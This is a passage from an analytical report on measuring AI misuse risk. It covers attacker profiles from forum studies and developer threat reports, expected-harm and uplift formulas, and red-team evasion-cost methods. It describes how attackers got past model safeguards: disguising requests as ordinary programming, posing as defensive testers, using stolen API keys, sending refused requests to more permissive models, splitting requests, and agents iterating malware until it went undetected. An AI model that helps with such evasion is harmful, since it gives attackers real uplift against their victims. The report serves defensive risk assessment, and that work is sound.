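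In early 2025, for example, a forum user posted a guide to disguising known malware with help from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A more experienced member replied that if the next generation of malware was being made this way, a threat analyst could finish a day's work in an hour. The guide's author had evidently got the model to cooperate by asking for part of the job that sounded like normal programming, so the problem wasn't a lack of jailbreak skill.

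Low-skilled users had more success with schemes that need little technical knowledge. They used chatbots to fill blogs with advertising, write e-books and talk to the victims of romance scams, though much of this still took a lot of manual work. In 2023, one seller offered AI-made nude images of any woman for $1 each, or 50 for $40. The researchers suggest tracking such prices to measure safeguards. If image models become harder to misuse, the price should rise, unless competition or a new unprotected model pushes it down. This would measure the cost of evasion to customers without anyone running an attack.

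From late 2024, forum users also complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open models they could run offline. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these models slower and less capable. When the researchers added threads up to July 2026, they found that many more users had adopted Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise.

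Anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about private groups, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason not to post it. The researchers reply that somebody would be selling the methods if they worked well, and their study found no such market. This argument is reasonable for methods that many people could use, but weaker for a method that stops working once it becomes known.

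Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill by buying jailbreaks. In 2023, Lin and colleagues examined 212 services that sold jailbroken models and traced them to only eight underlying services. An attacker's profile should therefore record the jailbreaks they can buy as well as the ones they can write.

### Organised groups

Developers can see what some organised criminals ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. The scammers in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and more like a native speaker's. An earlier network approached strangers with a friendly comment about golf, which a safeguard that checks one message at a time could not reasonably block.

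Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger case. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where three quarters of the profiles were invented people played by Claude. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for video calls, since the model couldn't make them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the model stayed in character in effectively every exchange investigators sampled. The studio needed business skills and access to accounts, but hardly any jailbreak skill.

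Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had much more field skill. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords the developers had left in it. Another broke into a software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work in that attack.

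The affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the customer pays for the use and the attacks look like the customer's own activity. An attacker can therefore have access to much more computing than the "money" line of a profile suggests.

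A single French-speaking activist used stolen keys in the same way for a month in spring 2026, while attacking European political parties and related organisations. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable website of people linked to a political movement. Anthropic presents this as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. But the activist had also built a custom program for finding exposed keys. Claude may have supplied much of the skill for that too, or the activist may already have been a good programmer. Nobody can measure the uplift without knowing what the activist could do unaided.

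All of these people had found a way to reach the model, so a profile should also record how an attacker could get access, whether by opening an account, buying one from a reseller, or stealing someone else's. Banning accounts is much less effective against someone with a supply of stolen keys than against someone with one account.

### State-backed teams

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic said the operators had claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source tools for testing network security. The model could then run the attacks itself instead of suggesting commands to a person. The group broke into government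 and infrastructure targets in several countries.

The group's individual methods were unremarkable. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, and several accounts they rated as low-risk used more. They think the group was unusually dangerous because it had built software around the model that linked one stage of an attack to the next. The forum researchers are more sceptical about how well this worked, and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

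By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that other attackers used similar methods. One team, whose behaviour matched a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones. Its agents tested whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. Human operators intervened mostly to adjust the instructions. Like the criminals, the team combined familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, but it had a longer list of specific targets.

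Another espionage operation shows how hard it can be to categorise attackers. Its Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations, and one of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. At least two of the operators were undergraduates. One was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. Anthropic found that some of the material they collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but that doesn't show that a state was paying them. They could reasonably be profiled as students, contractors or a state-backed team.

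### How well skill predicts danger

Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes attackers better than sophistication does. The main statistical evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8% of the variation in the other parts (0.28²).

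The tasks attackers requested were a better guide to their scores. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most attackers used Claude earlier, to prepare. For example, 69% used it to develop malware or other tools.

The weak correlation is not a good reason to drop skill from a profile. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, including damage that could have happened but didn't. The sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Skilled attackers are better at hiding, so those in the sample may be the careless ones, which could weaken the correlation.

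Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score, whereas the calculation of overlap multiplies them. They chose addition deliberately. If a beginner accidentally creates a program that spreads from computer to computer, a multiplied score would be zero because the beginner had no harmful intent, but defenders would still want to know about it. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the total is not a probability of harm, because someone with strong intent and no ability can score the same as someone with a bit of each.

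Medium- and high-risk accounts rose from about 33% of the total in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share could also have risen because low-risk users gave up, though the figures can't show whether this happened.

### When intent is hidden

The motives of field experts can be hard to judge. Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that could help either medicine or weapons. It doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic thinks attackers who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, since a careful attacker would describe the work as ordinary research. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Thousands of people worked for the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most believed their research was basic or defensive.

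In one case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Safeguards blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a platform for life scientists sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. The people in both cases knew their field well and got around the safeguards without a clever prompt.

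A classifier that reads requests can't reliably identify such users, because someone at a vaccine laboratory might ask the same question. Anthropic concludes that only verified users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities. That safeguard would depend on who the user is, so it would do little against someone with bad intentions who holds a genuine position at a respectable institute.

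### Whom the protections are meant to stop

RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. RAND describes five categories of attacker, each with a matching level of security. It also notes that AI companies' safety frameworks often define their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against. The table adds Anthropic's biology classifiers, which protect against misuse rather than theft.

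| Protection | Meant to stop | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND level 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Professionals who make a moderate effort |
| RAND level 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Insiders and crime syndicates |
| RAND level 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists | Leading state-backed hackers |
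| RAND level 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | The most capable states' top-priority operations |
| RAND level 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | No attacker by name |
| Anthropic's biology classifiers | Novices who want to make known weapons | Experts working on new toxins |

Level 2 omits insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still lose its model to an unhappy employee. Level 3 groups employees with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences differ. RAND is also unusually specific about frequency. Its fourth category covers operations that a leading state could carry out more than 100 times a year, the kind of figure needed for a population estimate.

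*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five categories to the theft of research ideas. The experts consulted thought that attackers in every category could feasibly exploit people, for example by getting an employee to talk too freely. An amateur using this method is not much less capable than a spy agency. Ranking attackers by overall capability works best when they all have to overcome the same technical barrier.

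RAND ranks attackers by their ability to break into computers, so its scale has no obvious place for a virologist with no hacking skill. A classifier aimed at novices is based on a ranking by skill in the relevant field, which has little to do with hacking. A developer could meet both standards without covering a trained scientist who buys access from a reseller, which is close to what happened in Anthropic's biology cases. The definition of "novice" also matters a great deal in safety cases, where developers estimate how much effort such a person would need.

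### The attackers nobody counts

Forum researchers advise readers not to panic, while Anthropic warns that lone attackers can now do the work of a team. They can both be right, because they draw on different cases. The forums contain many failed attempts by ordinary members, whereas Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". If most attackers gain very little from AI and a few gain a great deal, we would expect both findings, and the average uplift would be a poor guide to the harm.

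Companies also have to notice misuse before they can report it. Anthropic finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It learned of one propaganda operation from a tip by outside investigators, so its own systems had evidently missed the operation until then. The platform for life scientists used a service that didn't retain their conversations, so Anthropic couldn't see the content.

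The September report found no malicious use of the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a competitor copying a model's abilities. This is encouraging, since those models have the strongest safeguards. Attackers may have avoided these models or failed to get past their safeguards, or the company's monitoring may have missed the ones who succeeded.

Few published figures give a base rate. In one exception, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases alone would give a much darker impression. According to the forum study, security companies also have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

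Each developer also sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers usually combine AI with other tools and sometimes use different models for different steps. Companies could compare records to estimate roughly how many attackers they miss, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one company catches 80 groups, another catches 60, and 12 groups are on both lists. If the two companies detect groups independently and every group uses both models, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 12, or 400, of which they have caught 128. But careless groups are likely to be on both lists, so the true total would probably be higher.

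Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss people who use only open models on their own computers, like the forum users in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Developers receive no logs from them and have no accounts to ban. Other attackers use both kinds of model, like the Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report who ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. If a company's safeguards push such people towards private models, its records will show less misuse even if the harm has not fallen.

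## Calculating expected harm across an attacker population

After describing the attackers, an evaluator estimates their expected harm, which is the harm of each possible misuse multiplied by its probability, summed over attackers and attempts. This puts a beginner's scam and a spy agency's break-in on the same scale, so a developer can compare safeguards that stop different attackers.

### Building the formula

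Take one type of attacker, $a$. Let $n(a)$ be the number of attempts that people of this type make in a year, and $p(a)$ the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. The person then has to carry out the harm, which works with probability $q(a)$ and does damage $d(a)$. Expected harm is the product of these four numbers, added over all types:

$$H = \sum_{a} n(a)\,p(a)\,q(a)\,d(a)$$

Without $q$ and $d$, the sum would be the number of successful jailbreaks, which is the numerator of population vulnerability.

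Some of this harm would have happened without the model. Let $q_0(a)$ be the chance that the same person carries out the harm unaided. People whom the safeguards stop can still use their old methods, so the total harm from type $a$ is $n\,[\,p\,q + (1-p)\,q_0\,]\,d$ when the model exists and $n\,q_0\,d$ when it doesn't. Subtracting the second from the first and adding over types gives the uplift:

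$$U = \sum_{a} n(a)\,p(a)\,\big[q(a) - q_0(a)\big]\,d(a)$$

For someone who would never have tried without the model, $q_0$ is zero. If the model also helps people attack richer targets, the damage needs two values as well. Here is an invented example about theft:

| | Beginners | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5,000 | 200 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
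| Chance of carrying out the theft with help | 2.1% | 45% |
| Chance of carrying it out unaided | 0.1% | 40% |
| Damage per theft | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Thefts by people the model helped | $105,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Harm the model added | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Attackers stole $4.6 million with the model's help, only $600,000 more than they would have stolen without it, because the skilled attackers were already good at stealing. The beginners would have stolen almost nothing without the model.

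The result depends on what "without the model" means. If a free open model gives the same answers, withdrawing one company's chatbot changes very little, and the company can say that its uplift is close to zero. Every other developer with a similar model can say the same, even if their models together add a lot of harm. Anyone reporting uplift should therefore specify whether the comparison is with no AI at all or with every model except this one.

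### Comparing two safeguards

Suppose a developer must choose between two safeguards. Each year there are 10,000 casual attempts, which do 1 unit of harm per success, and 100 skilled attempts, which do $h$ units per success. These figures already account for the chance that the attacker carries out the harm and for harm that would have happened anyway.

| Safeguard | Casual attempts let through | Skilled attempts let through | Average success | Harm at $h=5$ | Harm at $h=15$ | Harm at $h=50$ |
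|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 1.8% | 500 | 1,300 | 4,100 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 1,100 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

Suppose a skilled success does $h$ times as much harm as a casual one. Safeguard A lets through 100 casual attempts and 80 skilled ones, for a total harm of $100 + 80h$. Safeguard B lets through 1,000 casual attempts and 20 skilled ones, for a total of $1{,}000 + 20h$. The totals are equal when $60h = 900$, or $h = 15$, so A is better if $h$ is below 15 and B is better if it is above 15.

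A does better on population vulnerability because its average success rate is lower. On worst-case vulnerability, B's 20% is better than A's 80%. Neither measure includes $h$, so each ranks A and B incorrectly for some values of $h$.

The number of skilled attempts matters as much as the harm each one does. The value of $h$ at which A and B tie changes with the attacker population, as does the break-even share of attackers for an image defence. With 20 skilled attempts a year instead of 100, $h$ would have to exceed 75 for B to be better, and with 1,000 it would only have to exceed 1.5.

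The formula multiplies within each type of attacker before adding because multiplying overall averages ignores which attempts succeed. At $h = 50$, the average attempt would do about 1.5 units of harm if it succeeded. Multiplying this by A's 180 successes gives 267 units, but the true figure is 4,100 because the attempts that A lets through are disproportionately the harmful ones. The same shortcut gives 1,515 for B, so A looks nearly six times better when it is really twice as bad.

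### Severity and the cost of acting

Most safety benchmarks count a harmful answer as a success for the attacker, no matter how hard it would be to act on. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the severity of a harm by the chance that the user can carry it out, given the model's response. The paper assumes that this chance falls as the execution cost rises, and it includes legal obstacles in that cost.

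An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored requests for cost and severity. Writing a threatening message scores 1 for cost, making methamphetamine 3, and developing a biological weapon 5. For severity, common scams score 2 and threats to civilisation score 5. On 115 requests, the model's cost scores matched human scores exactly 68% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because always answering 2 would be within one level for any request that people had scored 1, 2 or 3.

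The two scores also overlap, because the instructions for scoring severity told the model to consider how much expertise a person would need and whether the harm was feasible. Difficulty can therefore affect the result twice, through both the cost score and the severity score.

Chen and colleagues then compared the requests in benchmarks with those in real chats. They used moderation filters to find unsafe prompts in two public chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The average cost was 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat. In four popular benchmarks, it ranged from 1.5 to 2.1, which is 1.47 times as high on average. Benchmarks evidently contain more requests that would be hard to act on.

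This is useful evidence about what people commonly ask for, but rare requests barely change an average. If one unsafe WildChat prompt in 10,000 had a cost of 5 instead of the usual 1, the average would rise by only 0.0004.

The main finding is that models refuse costly threats more reliably than cheap ones. The researchers grouped the requests in one benchmark by cost and severity and measured how often a model complied. At severity 3, the model complied with 6.9% of requests with a cost of 1, about 1% of those with costs from 2 to 4, and none with a cost of 5. At severity 2, the rate fell from 38.2% for the cheapest requests to about 5% for the costliest. (The text and the caption name different sizes of gpt-oss. If it was the larger one, the model being tested had also assigned the costs.)

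Chen and colleagues call this "inverse risk calibration" because, of two equally severe harms, the easier one is more likely to happen. They also looked inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for a signal that it was about to refuse. The signal generally grew with severity, but across cost levels it was strongest at 5, fairly strong at 1 and weakest in the middle, so they concluded that the model has no usable representation of cost. A model could still refuse requests for high-cost harms more often if those requests tend to mention weapons and other subjects that developers train models to avoid.

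Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what people could do unaided, which their formula leaves out. Their chart of example harms includes a random stabbing, which is severe and easy to carry out, but a chatbot adds almost nothing to an attacker's ability to do it. In the uplift formula, $q$ and $q_0$ are both high and nearly equal. For a harm that is hard to carry out, $q$ may be small but $q_0$ much smaller still. A developer could therefore reasonably be stricter about some requests related to hard-to-execute harms, although easier harms where a chatbot does provide real help, such as writing a convincing scam message, deserve more attention than benchmarks give them.

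The formula also omits who is asking and how often. A request gets the same score whether ten people make it or ten million. How hard a request is to carry out also depends on the person, since growing a virus is routine for a virologist and close to impossible for most students. Chen and colleagues estimate something close to $q \times d$ for an unspecified attacker.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose that a cost of 1 converts to a likelihood score of 5, and a cost of 5 to a likelihood score of 1. A common scam with severity 2 and cost 1 then scores 2 × 5 = 10, while a threat to civilisation with severity 5 and cost 5 scores 5 × 1 = 5. If each severity level is instead ten times as bad as the one below, the severities become 10 and 10,000, and the products become 50 and 10,000.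 Both scales put the harms in the same order of severity, but the scam matters more on the first and the threat to civilisation matters more on the second. The likelihood scores have the same weakness, since the chance of success could fall by a factor of two or a thousand from one level to the next.

The paper also shows that attackers can exploit the pattern by splitting a difficult request into easier ones, so safeguards that evaluate each message separately can miss the overall purpose.

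### Whether attackers will use the help

A model's ability to help attackers is only one factor in how often people misuse it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators should also estimate whether attackers would adopt a technique the model helps with and how much damage it would do. They expect adoption to depend on whether AI makes an attack cheaper, lets one person attack many victims, requires little skill, and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts the technique, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

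Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing to warn against looking only at a model's ability. Language models could write good phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishers. They also cite Herley's suggestion that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, testing how convincing a model's emails are does not measure how useful the model is to those scammers.

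The figures are good evidence against assuming that better emails would immediately produce a proportional rise in harm. They don't rule out an effect from AI, because adoption may have been slow, and reported attacks also depend on defences and on how many victims complain.

The researchers then tested a common kind of misuse, asking a chatbot for help with small technical tasks during an attack. They wrote 100 requests based on known hacking techniques, each in a neutral version and a version that revealed the malicious purpose. They also ran two existing sets of cyber requests.

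| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with HarmBench cyber requests | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| Complied when the purpose was clear | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Complied with neutral requests | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Answered neutral requests correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

HarmBench, a standard benchmark, uses openly criminal requests, such as how to break into people's online accounts. An evaluator who used it to estimate $p(a)$ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 8%, but someone who asked for the same sort of help in ordinary technical language would succeed 93% of the time. The answers were often wrong, which lowers $q(a)$, though the grading relied partly on automatic matching of expected phrases and may have rejected some correct answers.

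Despite the chatbots' high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. They thought the chatbots saved attackers some time and helped them learn, but didn't enable beginners to complete an attack or anyone to attack on a much larger scale. They based the rating on reasoned judgement and didn't estimate how many attackers there are, how many attempts they make or how much damage they do. The rating is also out of date, because they warned that the risk would grow if AI automated more of an attack, and by September 2026 Anthropic was describing agents that did nearly all the work of breaking into the systems of a software company's customers.

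They also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. They accept that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection seems strongest for abilities that are improving quickly, because an estimate of adoption can be out of date before anyone acts on it.

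### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

AI companies usually base risk thresholds on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that these thresholds typically lack a specific threat model and that governments' thresholds are vague. It proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that an analyst can update as evidence arrives.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has built such networks for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, which multiplies how often attackers start an attack by the chance that they complete it and the harm that follows. One advantage of numerical predictions is that they are easier to disprove. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and annual losses stay flat, the model needs revising, whereas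 a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It uses RAND's five categories of attacker and gives budgets for the lowest three. An amateur in the first category has several days and up to $1,000, one to three people in the second have about $10,000, and a group of about ten professionals in the third has about $1 million. The fourth and fifth categories are state institutions that sabotage infrastructure or steal military secrets.

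Their most detailed example is a third-category group that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, stealing their data, encrypting it and demanding a ransom. These are the estimates for a world where AI gives attackers no real help:

| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
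| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

To succeed, a group must complete nine steps, such as breaking in, running its software and reaching other computers. The most likely value for the chance of completing each step ranges from 50% to 90%, and multiplying the nine values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times. At $815,000 per success, the expected harm is about $104 million a year.

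Help from AI would matter most at the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. An attacker has a 50% chance of getting malicious software to run, so making that step certain would double the overall success rate. The attacker already has a 90% chance of gathering the victim's files, so making that step certain would raise the overall rate by only 11%.

Murray and colleagues derive the figure of ten groups from a series of assumptions. They start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten, that 40% of the teams attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that remain break in through flaws in public-facing software. Their methods for estimating attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

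They had little choice, because criminals don't publish their failures. One published total, 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, would mean about 160,000 per criminal. That total probably counts every email or scan as an attempt, while Murray and colleagues count only attempts to break into a particular company, so mixing the two definitions would make the result absurd.

Completed attacks are easier to count, so they provide a check. The researchers found evidence of three or four per criminal per year, or about 35 for a team of ten. Multiplying their most likely values gives about 13 (200 × 6.4%). The difference is well within the ranges, but it suggests the central estimate might be too low.

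Changing only the first two rows of the table raises the estimated harm from about $4 million a year, with one group making 75 attempts, to about $1 billion, with 40 groups making 500 attempts each. Both quantities are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so the researchers draw random values from all the ranges many times and examine the spread of results, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation.

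### Adding AI to the estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts covered only the ransomware example. For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

The researchers compared human experts with experts simulated by a language model on the ransomware example. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. A developer who relied on the simulated experts in this case might have greatly underestimated the risk.

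With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose for seven of the nine kinds of attack. No category of attacker consistently gained the most, and no single quantity explained most of the increase. Separate estimates for a model that solves all the benchmark tasks were higher still, and they may now be more relevant because AI has improved a great deal in the past year.

For state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they described uncertainty. The formula for the average of an uncertain quantity was

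$$\mu = \frac{L + 4m + U}{6}$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. If the number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If a second expert agrees on 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average is 10. The estimate drops by a quarter because the second expert ignored the unlikely high values. Something similar happened when the simulated experts replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones.

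Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI model's abilities ($p(a) = 1$), because determined attackers could still jailbreak the leading models. This assumption is more reasonable for a state agency than for an amateur with $1,000, so it probably exaggerates the amateurs' share of the harm. Because of it, the published results also can't be used to compare safeguards. Anyone using their harm model would have to add a value of $p$ for each type of attacker, and an uplift model can help by relating $p$ to attackers' effort.

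The models also assume that defenders stay the same, although companies can use AI to find and fix their own flaws. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models are more useful for finding which assumptions matter and where experts disagree.

### The attacker who dominates the sum

The greatest weakness of any such calculation is that a few very rare attackers can account for most of the expected harm, and evidence about these attackers is the scarcest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare disasters contribute much of the average. They ask experts for typical values and ranges, but people find it hard to allow for extremes when estimating these.

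The two safeguards show how much this can matter. At $h = 5$, safeguard A was better, with 500 units of harm a year against 1,100 for B. We can add a type of attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and would do 10 million units of harm. We assume these attackers get past the safeguards as often as the other skilled ones, 80% of the time with A and 20% with B.

| Average rate of catastrophic attempts | Expected harm with A | Expected harm with B |
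|---|---|---|
| One in a million years | 508 | 1,102 |
| One in 10,000 years | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| One in 100 years | 80,500 | 21,100 |

At the lowest attempt rate, the extra attacker type makes no practical difference. At the highest, it causes over 99% of the harm with safeguard A and about 95% with safeguard B. The choice between the safeguards depends on whether the rate is above or below one attempt in 10,000 years.

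No developer can measure a rate that low. A developer that saw no attempts in ten years could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year ($e^{-0.3 \times 10} \approx 0.05$). That is 3,000 times the rate at which the safeguards tie, one attempt in 10,000 years, so ruling out the lower rate would take 30,000 years of records with no attempts. The damage is also uncertain, and if it could be ten times higher or lower, the safeguards could tie at any rate from one attempt in 1,000 years to one in 100,000.

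Aviation regulators work with very small probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that US rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Ten thousand aircraft in constant use would fly that long in about 11 years, so accidents would eventually expose a dangerous design. No comparable data exist on catastrophic attackers. The absence of recent biological attacks limits how common such attackers can have been, but that record comes mostly from a period before capable AI could help them.

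Analysts can estimate some parts of a rare event separately. Murray and colleagues describe work by Halstead and Righetti, who suppose that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become. An experiment could test the undergraduates' ability, but not how many of them would want to start an epidemic.

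Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the result can depend almost entirely on the highest guess. If an analyst treats the three rates in the table as equally likely, the expected harm is about 27,400 units with A and 7,800 with B, and 99% of the average rate comes from the highest guess. Lowering that guess to one attempt in 1,000 years reduces the figures to about 3,400 and 1,800. Using only the middle estimate would give the same expected harm for A and B.

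Reporting ordinary harm and catastrophic harm separately is more informative. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. In the example, a catastrophe is four times as likely with A as with B, whatever the rate of attempts, but B results in 600 more units of ordinary harm a year. The developer still has to decide whether a fourfold reduction in an unknown risk is worth the extra ordinary harm, but can at least tell others what rate of attempts would justify the decision.

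## Estimating risk from the effort needed to evade safeguards

Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker could get past the safeguards. An evaluator can improve on this by measuring how much effort, in time, skill or money, an attacker needs to get past them, and then estimating how many attackers would make that effort.

A success rate doesn't measure the effort needed to evade safeguards. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, and the other complies only on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries gives both models a success rate of 100%. Older branches of computer security avoid this problem by rating a system on its "work factor", the computing effort an intruder needs to break it.

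In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If every retry has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about 12 tries on average with Astra and two or three with GPT-5.6 Sol. At a minute per try, Astra adds less than ten minutes. But the same 91.5% rate could also mean that Astra refuses the same requests however often the attacker repeats them, in which case the attacker may need weeks to find a new method.

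### From harmful requests to a curve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate harm from the effort needed to evade its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this example, the developer argues that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. Without safeguards, the assistant would give attackers real help, so the argument depends on the safeguards working.

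The attackers in this safety case are novices, defined as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The calculation excludes experts and well-funded groups, and the developer relies on expert judgement to rule out serious added risk from them.

Specialists in the threat first write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need. If there are too many routes to harm to cover, they can choose tasks that are especially easy or look especially innocent. Someone who can't get help with those tasks probably can't get help with the others either.

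A red team then tries to get answers from the assistant. Its members may reword a request, split it up, or start with whichever request looks easiest. They can use anything a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give with no safeguards. Red-teamers can submit an answer every five minutes and lose nothing if it is wrong. This favors the red team, because a real novice who acts on a wrong answer loses time.

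The result is an evasion-cost curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

The developer measures the delay from account bans separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use. Suppose a red-teamer gets 30 requests answered in 20 hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking 15 hours to replace. The curve then shows 30 requests at 65 hours.

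The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next patch, while a novice busy with other work might use only about three answers a day. The test therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

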